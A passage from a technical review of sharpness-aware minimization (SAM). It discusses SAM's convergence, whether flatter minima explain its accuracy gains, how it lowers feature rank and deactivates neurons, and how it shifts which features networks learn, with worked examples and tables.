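where S is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, B is the batch size and γ measures how closely the noise in the gradients follows the curvature. The extra factor is greater than 1, so some minima that are stable under SGD are unstable under SAM.

At a higher learning rate of 0.1, the two-weight example shows the effect without any noise. Gradient descent can stay at minima with curvature up to 20, but un-normalised SAM with ρ = 0.1 can stay only where the curvature is below 10. Switching to SAM at (4, 0.25) makes the weights leave that minimum exponentially fast, and they can settle only in a flatter part of the valley, such as near (3, 0.33).

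Zhou and colleagues also checked experimentally that SAM's endpoint lay in the same valley as SGD's. The loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two endpoints, and the curvature was lower at the SAM end.

The theory is less complete than the experiments. It uses squared loss and leaves out SAM's normalisation, which matters most near a minimum. It also doesn't explain why the benefit of early SAM disappears. In the two-weight example the benefit would last, because gradient descent started at (1, 1) would stay there. In a real network, the weights may not yet have reached the final valley when an early SAM phase ends.

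### Why SAM may not settle at a minimum

The bouncing that moves SAM along the valley also keeps the loss above its minimum. In the example, with the original learning rate of 0.02, the loss is about 0.003 when SAM bounces around (4, 0.25) and about 0.000004 around (1, 1), where the curvature is lower. The distance of each bounce is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero also shrinks the bounces.

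Earlier proofs that SAM converges assumed a radius that shrinks during training, or left out the normalisation. Si and Yun study SAM as used in practice, with a constant radius and normalised perturbations. They prove that SAM approaches the minimum when gradients are full-batch and the loss has positive curvature everywhere. With a learning rate suited to the number of steps T, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks like 1/T², whereas for gradient descent it shrinks exponentially.

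For non-convex losses, SAM's convergence guarantee includes an error term that more training does not remove. If β is the loss's greatest curvature and ρ is SAM's perturbation radius, the average squared gradient norm is at most β²ρ² plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of training steps T grows. With β = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the guarantee would still hold if SAM stopped where the gradient norm is 5.

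Si and Yun show that such a remainder is sometimes real. In their example, the loss is a sine wave whose valleys are 1.2ρ apart, so the move to the ascent point carries the weight over the next hill. SAM stops partway up a slope, ρ/5 from the nearest minimum. The gradient there is not zero, but SAM updates the weight using only the gradient at the ascent point, which is zero because that point is exactly at the bottom of the next valley.

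Mini-batches can stop SAM from reaching the minimum even when the average loss is a simple bowl. In another of Si and Yun's examples, the average loss has its minimum at zero, but two thirds of the sampled losses have a peak at 7ρ/6. Near this peak, the ascent step overshoots to the far side, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the update moves the weight towards the peak. Once the weight is within ρ of the peak, it stays there and never reaches the minimum.

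Both constructions depend on the loss changing shape over distances comparable to ρ. They rule out a general guarantee of convergence, but they do not show that ordinary networks get stuck this way.

Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, calculate how close SAM can get for a family of rules between the normalised and un-normalised versions. The perturbation is

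ε = ρg/‖g‖^α,

with α = 1 for ordinary SAM and α = 0 for the un-normalised version. For any α above zero, their full-batch guarantee holds only down to a gradient norm of (Lρ)^(1/α), where L is an upper limit on the curvature. They call this level the stationarity floor. On the quadratic ½x² with a learning rate of 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gradient norm settles at exactly 0.1 for α = 1 and at 0.01 for α = ½.

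One proposed remedy is to cap the perturbation. Far from a minimum the rule is unchanged, but near one the perturbation becomes proportional to the gradient and shrinks with it. On a five-variable test function, ordinary SAM still had a gradient norm of 0.007 after 10,000 updates, while a capped version with α = ½ got below 10⁻¹⁰ in 136 updates.

It is not obvious that this improves neural network training. Un-normalised SAM uses a perturbation proportional to the gradient, and in Si and Yun's plot it stops at the first minimum it reaches. Capping the perturbation should therefore end the drift towards flatter minima as well as the bouncing. Adly and Le report gradient norms and losses, not flatness, and they explicitly do not claim that SAM must select a flatter minimum.

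### Is flatness the reason for better accuracy?

In the two-weight example, SAM moves the weights from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1). This reduces the curvature from 16 to 2 but does not change accuracy, because both networks multiply their input by 1. The network at (100, 0.01) does the same, although its curvature is 10,000.

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that the weights of any network with ReLU neurons can be rescaled to change its sharpness without changing its output. An accurate network can be made as sharp as one likes, so low curvature is not necessary for good accuracy, and a difference in curvature between two networks may have no bearing on their accuracy.

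One reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not affect because it allows each weight to change in proportion to its size. In the example, this means multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. At every minimum, the result is a two-by-two matrix of 1s, whose largest eigenvalue is 2. The points (4, 0.25), (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) therefore have the same adaptive sharpness, as they should, because the networks compute the same function. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, adaptive sharpness also tracked the gap between training and test performance better than ordinary sharpness did. But this was a correlation across training settings, and a setting such as the learning rate can affect both sharpness and accuracy without one causing the other.

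Rescaling is also a special case, because different minima in a large network usually compute different functions. A preference for flat minima could therefore change the accuracy, but whether the accuracy improves depends on the data.

Suppose a model predicts a²p + b²q from two measurements, p and q, where a and b are the weights. Its one training example has p = 1, q = 2 and a target of 1. One minimum is a = 1 and b = 0, which ignores q and has a curvature of 4. Another is a = 0 and b² = ½, which ignores p and has a curvature of 8. For a new input with p = 1 and q = 4, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. SAM would drift towards the first, only because p is smaller than q in the training example. If the target actually depends on q, the flattest minimum gives the wrong answer.

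Experiments that change sharpness and measure accuracy are more informative than correlations between the two. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, did this by training with SAM at increasing values of ρ, using small and large batches and two learning rates. With small batches, a larger ρ lowered λ_max and raised test accuracy, as the usual explanation predicts. With large batches, a larger ρ still lowered λ_max, but accuracy did not improve, and in one comparison it fell slightly. A lower λ_max is therefore not enough to produce SAM's gain.

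A defender of flatness could answer that λ_max is the wrong measure. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM reduces λ_max when it uses the full training set and the trace when it uses single examples. Small batches are closer to the second case, so perhaps the trace matters for accuracy. Wen and colleagues think the trace is more likely than λ_max to matter in practice. This would also fit Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM tends to work better when it computes each perturbation on fewer examples. But no theorem covers the batch sizes in between, and small batches also change other things, such as the amount of noise in each step. Testing the idea would require varying the trace while holding the batch size fixed.

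Generalisation theory does not establish that flatter minima explain the better accuracy either. The existing bounds apply to a network with random noise added to its weights, not to the trained network itself. They also depend on the average sharpness at a finite radius, whereas Wen and colleagues' results hold as the radius approaches zero. Bartlett and colleagues call the link between wide minima and accuracy on new data the most important problem their work leaves open.

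Surveys of trained networks disagree on whether flatter minima generalise better. Wen and colleagues cite a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2019), in which measures based on sharpness correlated most strongly with generalisation of all those tested. Springer and colleagues say that later work conflicts with this, because some sharp minima generalise well and some flat ones generalise poorly. They cite Dinh and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues, and three papers from 2022 and 2023 for this view.

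Zhou and colleagues' switching experiments are perhaps the best evidence that flatness explains SAM's better accuracy. Sharpness and test error both fell when training ended with SAM, and both stayed high when it ended with SGD. If flatness were only a by-product of SAM, it would not have to track accuracy so closely. But the switch changes every gradient in the final epochs, so any other effect SAM has in that phase would appear at the same time.

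Recent work has not settled whether changes in the loss surface explain SAM's better accuracy. Chen and Zhou point out that SAM computes a gradient at the ascent point but applies it at the current weights, so the step need not reduce the worst loss near those weights. They nevertheless explain SAM's success by its effect on that worst loss. When they plotted the loss surface during the training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they found that the gradient from the ascent point was often an inaccurate guide to where the loss is highest, and that how accurate it was varied widely. If SAM works by reducing the worst nearby loss, a better guide should raise test accuracy. Their method XSAM, which searches for a better direction, raised it consistently in their tests, but the gains were small.

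On this evidence, SAM finds flatter minima, and flatness may explain part of its advantage, but the largest eigenvalue alone cannot explain all of it. Springer and colleagues instead study how the perturbation changes each gradient and, through it, the features the network learns.

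## Fewer active neurons and lower-rank features

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a network's activations usually vary in fewer directions after training with SAM than after ordinary training. In some networks, many neurons also stop responding to any training image. The team then tested whether these changes explain SAM's better accuracy.

### Measuring feature rank

The feature rank of a layer is the smallest number of principal components that together cover 99% of the variance in its activations. To compute it, one runs a set of images through the network and puts the layer's activations in a matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. The first principal component is the direction in which the rows vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.

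Unlike feature rank, the rank of a matrix in linear algebra counts every direction with any variance. If four directions hold 90%, 9.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of the variance, the feature rank is 2, but it would be 4 with a threshold of 99.99%.

### Results for image classifiers

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with a range of perturbation radii ρ. On all three datasets, a larger ρ gave a lower feature rank throughout training in the third of the network's four groups of layers. Ranks were nearly the same on training and test images, and the trend held at thresholds of 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The trend depended on data augmentation (random crops and mirror images) and did not appear with weight decay alone.

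Ordinary training already reduces the feature rank in the last group of layers to about the number of classes, an effect known as neural collapse, so the study compared ranks in earlier layers. On CIFAR-10, the final rank in the last group was 10 with SGD and slightly higher with SAM.

Rank and accuracy respond differently to ρ. The results for adaptive SAM, with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, are an example:

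| ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 7.29 | 6.53 | 6.38 | 7.12 | 10.64 |
| Feature rank | 5,048 | 4,801 | 4,699 | 4,578 | 4,383 |

The error falls and then rises, while the rank keeps falling.

For ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured published models. Most were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and combine information between them through a mechanism called attention. The models also included an MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers for this instead. The table gives each model's feature rank with standard training, then with SAM.

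| Network | After half the blocks | After three quarters | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 412 → 346 | 467 → 426 | 680 → 617 |
| ViT-B/32 | 390 → 362 | 484 → 440 | 672 → 654 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 425 → 369 | **301 → 477** | 695 → 620 |

Two larger transformers showed bigger drops after three quarters of their blocks, from 595 to 314 and from 595 to 442. The Mixer's rise at the same depth is the only exception, and Andriushchenko and colleagues do not explain it. Differences in training other than SAM may have contributed. The SAM models come from *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021), which replaced the Mixer's original strong augmentation with basic preprocessing. If the standard Mixer was trained with the original recipe, the two Mixers also differ in augmentation.

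### Image-text models

Contrastive training teaches an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption. Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer and the language model BERT in this way on MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. SAM greatly lowered the rank of both encoders' outputs and reduced errors in matching images to captions. The rank of the text features fell even when BERT stayed frozen and training changed only a single linear layer on top of it.

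OpenAI researchers had already noticed the effect at a larger scale while building the image generator DALL·E 2. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal et al., 2022) reports that training the image-text model CLIP with SAM drastically reduced the rank of its outputs and slightly improved its evaluation scores. The researchers could reconstruct the image representations from 319 of their 1,024 principal components with less than 1% average squared error. As a result, one version of their generator had to predict only a third as many tokens.

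### Inactive neurons in a two-layer network

To find out where the low rank comes from, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned to a network small enough to examine neuron by neuron:

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(zⱼ), with zⱼ = wⱼ·x.

Here σ is the ReLU, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and zⱼ is its pre-activation, the value before the ReLU. A fixed "teacher" network with 3 such neurons labelled 20 random inputs, and a "student" with 100 neurons learned to reproduce the labels. Training used SAM only for the first half, because a large ρ prevented full convergence.

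Without SAM, the student's feature rank was 19 at a threshold of 99.99%. That is the maximum, since 20 points can vary in at most 19 directions around their mean. SAM reduced the rank to 4. At the largest radius, 0.6, 90 of the 100 neurons were inactive on every training example. Their columns in the activation matrix are all zeros, so the matrix's rank cannot exceed 10.

Because these neurons were inactive on every example, they limited the rank of the features. Being inactive on most examples would not necessarily have done so. If each of 100 neurons responded to a different one of 100 images, only 1% of the neurons would be active for any given image, but the features would have the highest possible rank.

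### The two parts of the weight update

A single SAM step shows how neurons can become inactive. Take one training example with target y and loss ½r², where r = f(x) − y is the error, and suppose that r is positive. Let G be the length of the gradient of f with respect to all the weights. Moving to the ascent point has two effects that matter for an active neuron j:

- The error grows from r to about r + ρG.
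- The outgoing weight grows from aⱼ to aⱼ + ρσ(zⱼ)/G, because σ(zⱼ) is the slope of the output with respect to aⱼ.

The gradient for wⱼ is the error times the outgoing weight times x. Inserting the two new values and dropping terms in ρ² gives

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η(r + ρG) aⱼ x − ηρ(r/G) σ(zⱼ) x.

SAM's update to wⱼ has two terms. The first fits the data and equals SGD's step multiplied by 1 + ρG/r. The second is specific to SAM and lowers the pre-activation by ηρ(r/G)σ(zⱼ)‖x‖², so it acts most on the neurons that respond most strongly. If the error is negative, the data-fitting term changes direction, but the second term still lowers the pre-activation.

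For example, let x = 1 and y = 1.5, with two neurons whose incoming weights are 2 and 0.5 and whose outgoing weights are both 1. The output is 2.5, so r = 1 and G = 2.5. With η = ρ = 0.1, SGD lowers both incoming weights by 0.1. SAM's data-fitting term lowers both by 0.125, and its second term lowers the first weight by a further 0.008 and the second by a further 0.002. The totals are 0.133 and 0.127, close to the 0.135 and 0.128 of an exact SAM step.

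Andriushchenko and colleagues derived the same two terms from the gradient-norm approximation. When they trained the small network with a gradient-norm penalty instead of SAM, the feature rank and the number of active neurons fell in the same way.

In the example, the second term reduces each pre-activation by 0.4%. This brings it closer to zero but never below, so the term cannot switch a neuron off by itself. The data-fitting term or other training examples must also lower the pre-activation. A step that weakens a strong response to one input also lowers the response to similar inputs, which can make a weak response negative. Once a neuron in this network is inactive on every training example, its gradient is zero at the ascent point too, so it stays inactive.

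Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that SAM can suppress redundant activations, meaning those the network can fit the training data without. A neuron that detects a backdoor trigger is not redundant on poisoned data, which may be why SAM can have the opposite effect on such neurons. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) links the reduction in activations to its results on wrong labels.

### Why this is not weight decay

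Weight decay also favours low-rank features in some settings, but it shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. SAM's second term acts only on active neurons, and it fades as the error approaches zero. In the two-layer experiment, the total weight norm rose with ρ. Neurons were inactive because their pre-activations had become negative, where the ReLU outputs zero, not because they had lost their weights.

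SAM increased weight norms in large networks too. Chen, Hsieh and Gong report that the norm rose from 269 to 354 for ViT-B/16 and from 198 to 390 for Mixer-B/16, even though λ_max fell from 739 to 21 and from 1,644 to 23. Theories in which small weights lead to low rank therefore do not explain SAM's effect.

### Deeper networks

The two-layer account applies only partly to deeper networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whose blocks end in a ReLU. They counted a neuron as active if it reached at least 5% of the layer's maximum activation on at least one image. In the last group of layers, all neurons were active after ordinary training and 77% after SAM with ρ = 0.6. But the feature rank did not closely follow the number of active neurons, so pruning is probably not the only cause of the lower rank.

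In the vision transformer trained on MS-COCO, the number of active neurons did not fall. Attention blocks gradually raised the feature rank from one layer to the next, but by less when ρ was larger. The fully connected blocks raised the rank at some depths and lowered it at others. Most of the reduction therefore came from attention. The frozen BERT experiment also rules out pruning as a general explanation, because the only trained part on the text side was a linear layer, which has no ReLU to switch off.

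Chen, Hsieh and Gong found that SAM reduced the share of neurons active for a given image in the first few layers of the Mixer and, to a lesser extent, in the first layer of a vision transformer. This share can fall without any neuron becoming permanently inactive. In most layers of their vision transformer, it was below 10% even without SAM. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports similar sparsity in ordinary transformers and shows that dead neurons do not cause it. With SAM, the norm of the Mixer's activations rose in all three blocks that Chen, Hsieh and Gong list, from 75 to 216 in the last one.

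### Later theory

The derivation for the two-layer network describes one step, and does not prove that training ends with low-rank features. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, point this out and prove a stronger result for a different two-layer network. Its activation function always slopes upwards, as x³ + x does, so its neurons have no flat region in which to switch off. They fix every outgoing weight at 1 and assume at least as many input dimensions as training examples. Among all weights that fit the data exactly, the trace of the Hessian is then lowest when, on each example, all neurons have the same pre-activation. This gives the features rank one without most neurons being inactive. For example, with 100 neurons and a target of 50, each neuron would output 0.5.

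Gatmiry and colleagues prove that SGD with random label noise and a small enough learning rate reaches such a solution. They conclude that SAM with one example per step, which also reduces the trace, leads to low-rank features too.

However, a flat minimum need not have low-rank features. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) shows for squared loss that a low trace limits how strongly the output can respond to small changes in the input, for given sizes of weights and inputs. A low trace does not limit the number of directions in which the output varies. That number depends on the ratios between the variances, so two directions with variance 4 count the same as two with variance 1. This result concerns small changes around one input, whereas feature rank is measured across many inputs, but it shows why reducing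 sharpness and reducing rank are separate effects.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, object that the two-layer account requires a shallow network and SAM, while sparse activations also appear in deep networks after ordinary training. For a ReLU layer in a deep network, they derive

average number of active neurons = F / D.

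F measures flatness as the average squared gradient for the layer's incoming weights, with higher values meaning less flatness. D is the average contribution of one active neuron to that squared gradient. The equation holds at both sharp and flat points, so it does not establish that flatness causes sparsity. In the paper's vision transformers, F rose during training, and activations became sparse because D rose faster.

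They also question whether training favours small activations. They gave a vision transformer activation functions with a flat stretch where the output was not zero. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on that stretch, with zero slope but a non-zero activation. A ReLU cannot separate these two properties, because its output is zero exactly where it is flat. But they did not train these networks with SAM. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' two-layer experiments, SAM also reduced the number of active units with the tanh and absolute-value functions, neither of which is flat at zero. SAM may therefore lower activations in a way that ordinary training does not.

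### Does low rank improve accuracy?

If low-rank features caused SAM's better accuracy, imposing them without SAM should also improve accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO by replacing the weight matrix of each encoder's last layer with a product of two smaller matrices, W = UV. They varied the inner dimension h, which caps the rank of the output.

This bottleneck hardly changed the two retrieval error rates, the shares of images or captions matched to the wrong partner. One fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, and the other rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM reduced both rates, by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

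The test is limited because the bottleneck restricts only the last layer, while SAM lowers the rank at several depths and keeps directions that suit the data. But the results for adaptive SAM are also evidence against low rank as the cause of SAM's gain in accuracy, since the lowest rank came with the highest test error. The timing is further evidence against it, because the term that lowers pre-activations is strongest early in training, when errors are large, whereas Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly all of the gain from the last few epochs. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that low rank is a side effect of SAM, though a useful one for compressing features or searching through them quickly.

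A network can represent just as many useful features at a lower rank. A linear probe may need only one direction to distinguish water from land, so a layer can lose many directions that carry little information and still represent both the bird and the background more clearly than before. Low rank is therefore compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that SAM improves the representation of several features at once.

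## Which features are learned: easy, hard and rare ones

When several features predict the same label, networks trained with SGD tend to represent the simplest one well and the others poorly. Researchers call this simplicity bias. One dataset for studying it, CIFAR-MNIST, joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. Every airplane comes with a 0 and every automobile with a 1, so a network can get all the labels right from the digit alone. Once it does so confidently, the loss and the gradients that could improve its response to the photograph are both near zero.

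A correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but not where people use the network, as with birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. The developer may not know in advance which correlations are spurious, so a network that represents all the features is safer. Springer and colleagues argue that SAM produces such networks more often than SGD does, although its objective does not refer to features.

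### Probe errors on four datasets

They trained networks with both methods on four datasets, each with two labelled features, and then tested both features with linear probes on balanced images. For CelebA (photographs of faces) and Waterbirds, they started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-MNIST and FMNIST-MNIST, which pairs pictures of clothing with digits, they trained small networks from scratch. The "easy" feature is the one with the lower probe error after SGD.

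The table gives probe errors in per cent, with the standard deviation over four random seeds.

| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour (easy) | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| | Gender (hard) | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type (easy) | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 |
| | Background (hard) | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
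| | Photograph (hard) | 12.7 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.5 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 5.8 ± 4.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| | Clothing (hard) | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 10.5 ± 0.4 |

The clearest result for a hard feature is on CelebA, where the error for gender fell by 5.8 percentage points, several times the variation between seeds. On Waterbirds, the error for the background fell by 2.1 points, but this is within the spread of the SAM runs, so four seeds are too few to establish a difference. The same is true of the clothing feature.

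In these measurements, SAM improved at least one of the two features on every dataset and made neither worse. Springer and colleagues describe the effect as balancing, but the hard feature gained most only on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST. On FMNIST-MNIST, nearly all of the improvement was in the easy feature. On Waterbirds, the error for the easy feature fell by a third and the error for the hard one by a tenth. The easy feature in Waterbirds is the bird, so its improvement is the useful one for a bird classifier.

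A network's final layer may ignore a feature that a probe can detect. To benefit from the better features, a developer would therefore have to retrain that layer on images without the spurious correlation, as the probes imitate. Springer and colleagues do not claim that SAM stops the original classifier from relying on a spurious feature.

They also tested SAM on three datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which the kind of image changes between training and testing. PACS, for example, contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. For each kind, they trained a network on the other three, fitted a linear probe to training images of the missing kind and measured the probe's accuracy on test images of that kind. SAM raised accuracy on sketches from 89.3% to 90.8%, and on clip art in the OfficeHome dataset from 71.6% to 74.5%. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs,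 the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points.

These gains are consistent in direction, but the results include no measure of variation between runs. The probe is trained on images of the new kind, so the test measures how useful the features are after some adaptation, not how well the network would handle an unfamiliar kind of image without it. DomainBed doesn't label features as easy or hard, so a better score could come from improvement in either kind.

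### How the ascent point changes the gradient

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a small network whose last layer keeps the two features apart:

f(x) = v_e Φ_e(x) + v_h Φ_h(x).

Here Φ_e and Φ_h are the outputs of the earlier layers for the easy and the hard feature, and v_e and v_h are the last-layer weights. The analysis also simplifies SAM by perturbing only v_e and v_h, although the update still changes every layer.

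Take an image with label y, which is +1 or −1, and the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. The image's contribution to the update of the earlier layers is proportional to

λ · y · (v_e ∇Φ_e + v_h ∇Φ_h), with λ = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))).

The factor λ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, so images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute little. The term in brackets sets the step size for each feature.

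Moving to the ascent point changes v_e and v_h, which affects both parts of the formula. The move lowers each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature supports the correct labels in the batch. A well-learned feature supports them strongly, so its weight usually falls most.

Suppose a batch has two images, both with label +1, and both last-layer weights are 1. For image A, the easy feature is 3 and the hard feature is 0, so the classification depends entirely on the easy one. For image B, both features are 1. With ρ = 0.5, the move to the ascent point has these effects:

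| | Current weights | Ascent point |
|---|---|---|
| v_e | 1 | 0.55 |
| v_h | 1 | 0.79 |
| λ for image A | 0.047 | 0.163 |
| λ for image B | 0.119 | 0.208 |
| A's share of the total λ | 28% | 44% |

Both images get more weight at the ascent point because the loss is higher there. Their λ values are also closer together, so image A's share rises from 28% to 44%. SGD would largely ignore image A because the easy feature already classifies it well, but the hard feature has the most room to improve on that image. Methods such as GroupDRO and Just Train Twice deliberately re-weight training examples for a similar purpose.

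SAM also changes the step sizes. In the bracket, it multiplies the easy feature's gradient by 0.55 and the hard feature's by 0.79, so the ratio of the hard feature's step to the easy one's grows by a factor of about 1.45. In Springer and colleagues' own experiment the multipliers differed more, with the easy feature's below 1 and the hard feature's above 1.

For a single example and an exponential loss, they also derive how much the move changes λ:

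log(λ at the ascent point / λ at the current weights) ≈ ρ‖∇f‖.

If SAM perturbs only the last layer, ‖∇f‖ is the length of the feature vector, so an image that produces strong features gains more weight than one that produces weak features. Images with strong features usually start with a low λ, so this makes the weights more even. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient norm depends on the input in more complicated ways, and Springer and colleagues offer the formula only as intuition for that case.

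### The line-and-spiral test

The formula describes how SAM changes a single update, but does not show whether that change is what improves the hard feature. To test this, Springer and colleagues built a dataset in which each example has four coordinates. The first two give a point on one half of a straight line, and the other two give a point on one arm of a spiral. Either pair determines the label, but the spiral is harder to learn, and winding it more tightly increases the difficulty.

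Both methods learned to classify the examples perfectly. SGD learned the line but represented the spiral poorly, whereas the simplified SAM learned both. The error on the spiral feature fell as ρ increased from zero, and this held for several degrees of spiral tightness. The network has a separate output for each feature, so no probe was needed.

They then imitated SAM's two effects separately by training with SGD and putting a fixed ratio of v_h to v_e into one part of the gradient formula at a time. Changing the ratio only in λ reproduces the re-weighting of examples, and changing it only in the bracket reproduces the different step sizes. Each change alone reduced the error on the spiral by a similar amount. Both changes together matched the simplified SAM, so the two effects appear to account for its whole benefit in this small network.

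The benefit persisted when the researchers added several kinds of noise to the features. It also held over a wide range of batch sizes but declined with very large batches. Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy on ordinary images, where a larger ρ helped only with small batches.

The evidence from real images is less complete. Springer and colleagues ran ordinary SAM on CelebA and Waterbirds and found that the λ values were more even at the ascent point than at the current weights, as the explanation predicts. Using probes to estimate each feature's contribution, they also found that SAM gave more weight to images that the hard feature fitted poorly, and less to images that the easy feature fitted poorly.

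They could not verify the change in step sizes on real data. An ordinary network has no single weight for "background" or "gender", and ordinary SAM perturbs every layer, so measuring the effect would require knowing how each layer represents each feature. Extrapolating from the small network, they suspect that SAM inhibits well-learned features at every layer. The test that isolates each effect also exists only for lines and spirals. On real images, the re-weighting accompanies better features, but no experiment shows that it causes them.

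### A case where only the smaller feature survives

Features can also differ in strength instead of complexity. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study this case in diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough for them to calculate the whole course of training. With two layers and two features, the network is

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the weights of one layer and v₁ and v₂ those of the other. Each feature passes through its own pair of weights, and the product of the pair is the feature's coefficient in the output.

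Most of the theory uses a single training example, μ, with label +1. For μ = (1, 2), the second feature is the major one because it has the larger value, and the first is the minor one. If the two layers start with equal weights, the weights stay equal, so one number w_j describes each pair and the coefficient is w_j².

In a one-layer network, SAM and gradient descent eventually weight the features in the same proportions for almost any dataset that a linear classifier can separate. With two layers, they can behave completely differently. Moon and colleagues first show this for ℓ∞-SAM, a variant that limits the largest change to any single weight instead of the length of the whole change. Its ascent step moves every weight by exactly ρ, up or down depending on the sign of that weight's gradient.

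For positive weights, raising the loss means lowering them, so each w_j becomes w_j − ρ at the ascent point. After a rescaling of time that removes a factor common to all the weights, very small training steps follow

gradient descent: dw_j/dt = μ_j w_j

ℓ∞-SAM: dw_j/dt = μ_j (w_j − ρ).

A weight that starts above ρ therefore grows without limit, and one that starts exactly at ρ stays there. A weight that starts below ρ shrinks to zero because the ascent step makes it negative. If both weights of a pair are negative at the ascent point, increasing either would lower the output, so the gradient step decreases both. SAM applies that decrease to the original, positive weights.

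With μ = (1, 2), ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the solution is

w₁ = 1 + 0.5eᵗ and w₂ = 1 − 0.5e²ᵗ.

The second weight reaches zero at t = ½ ln 2, or about 0.347, and stays there.

| Rescaled time | w₁ | w₂ | Minor coefficient, w₁² | Major coefficient, w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| 0.347 | 1.71 | 0 | 2.91 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.36 | 0 | 5.57 | 0 |
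| 2 | 4.69 | 0 | 22.04 | 0 |

Only the minor feature remains. With gradient descent from the same starting point, both coefficients grow, but the major one grows faster and overtakes the minor one when both reach 20.25. Its share of the total then approaches 100%.

The result depends on the starting weights, so ℓ∞-SAM does not generally favour minor features in this network. Starting from (0.5, 1.5), it would eliminate the minor feature instead. If both weights start above 1, both features grow and the major one dominates, as with gradient descent. If both weights start below 1, both features disappear.

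With three layers, a minor feature can win even if no weight starts below ρ. The dominant feature is the one with the largest μ_j(α_j − ρ), where α_j is its starting weight in every layer. For example, if the minor feature has μ = 1 and α = 3 and the major feature has μ = 2 and α = 1.8, the major feature wins under gradient descent (ρ = 0), by 3.6 to 3. Under ℓ∞-SAM with ρ = 1, the minor feature wins by 2 to 1.6, because subtracting ρ raises the ratio between the starting weights from about 1.7 to 2.5.

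### Minor features first, major ones later

Ordinary SAM, which Moon and colleagues call ℓ2-SAM, limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. If a two-layer diagonal network is trained this way, its loss approaches zero and the proportions of its coefficients settle, then those proportions are the same as under gradient descent. With a single training example, the network ends up relying on the major feature. Unlike gradient descent, though, SAM amplifies the minor features first for some starting weights and moves on to the larger ones later. Moon and colleagues call this sequential feature amplification.

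The ascent step changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. In the two-layer network, w_j becomes

w_j(1 − ρμ_j/n), with n = √2 · √(Σ μ_j²w_j²).

Here n is the length of the gradient after removing the factor common to all the weights. Since μ_j appears inside the bracket, the ascent step weakens major features by a larger share than minor ones. The growth rate of each coefficient is then

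2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n).

The first factor is larger for major features and the second is larger for minor ones. Their product is largest for a feature with μ_j = n/(2ρ), so which feature grows fastest changes with n.

One of Moon and colleagues' examples has five features with μ = (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), ρ = 1 and starting weights of 0.4. At the start n is 7.8, and the formula gives these growth rates as it increases:

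| | μ_j = 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 7.8 (start) | **3.9** | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| n = 12 | 5.3 | 5.8 | **6.0** | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| n = 20 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 | **9.6** |

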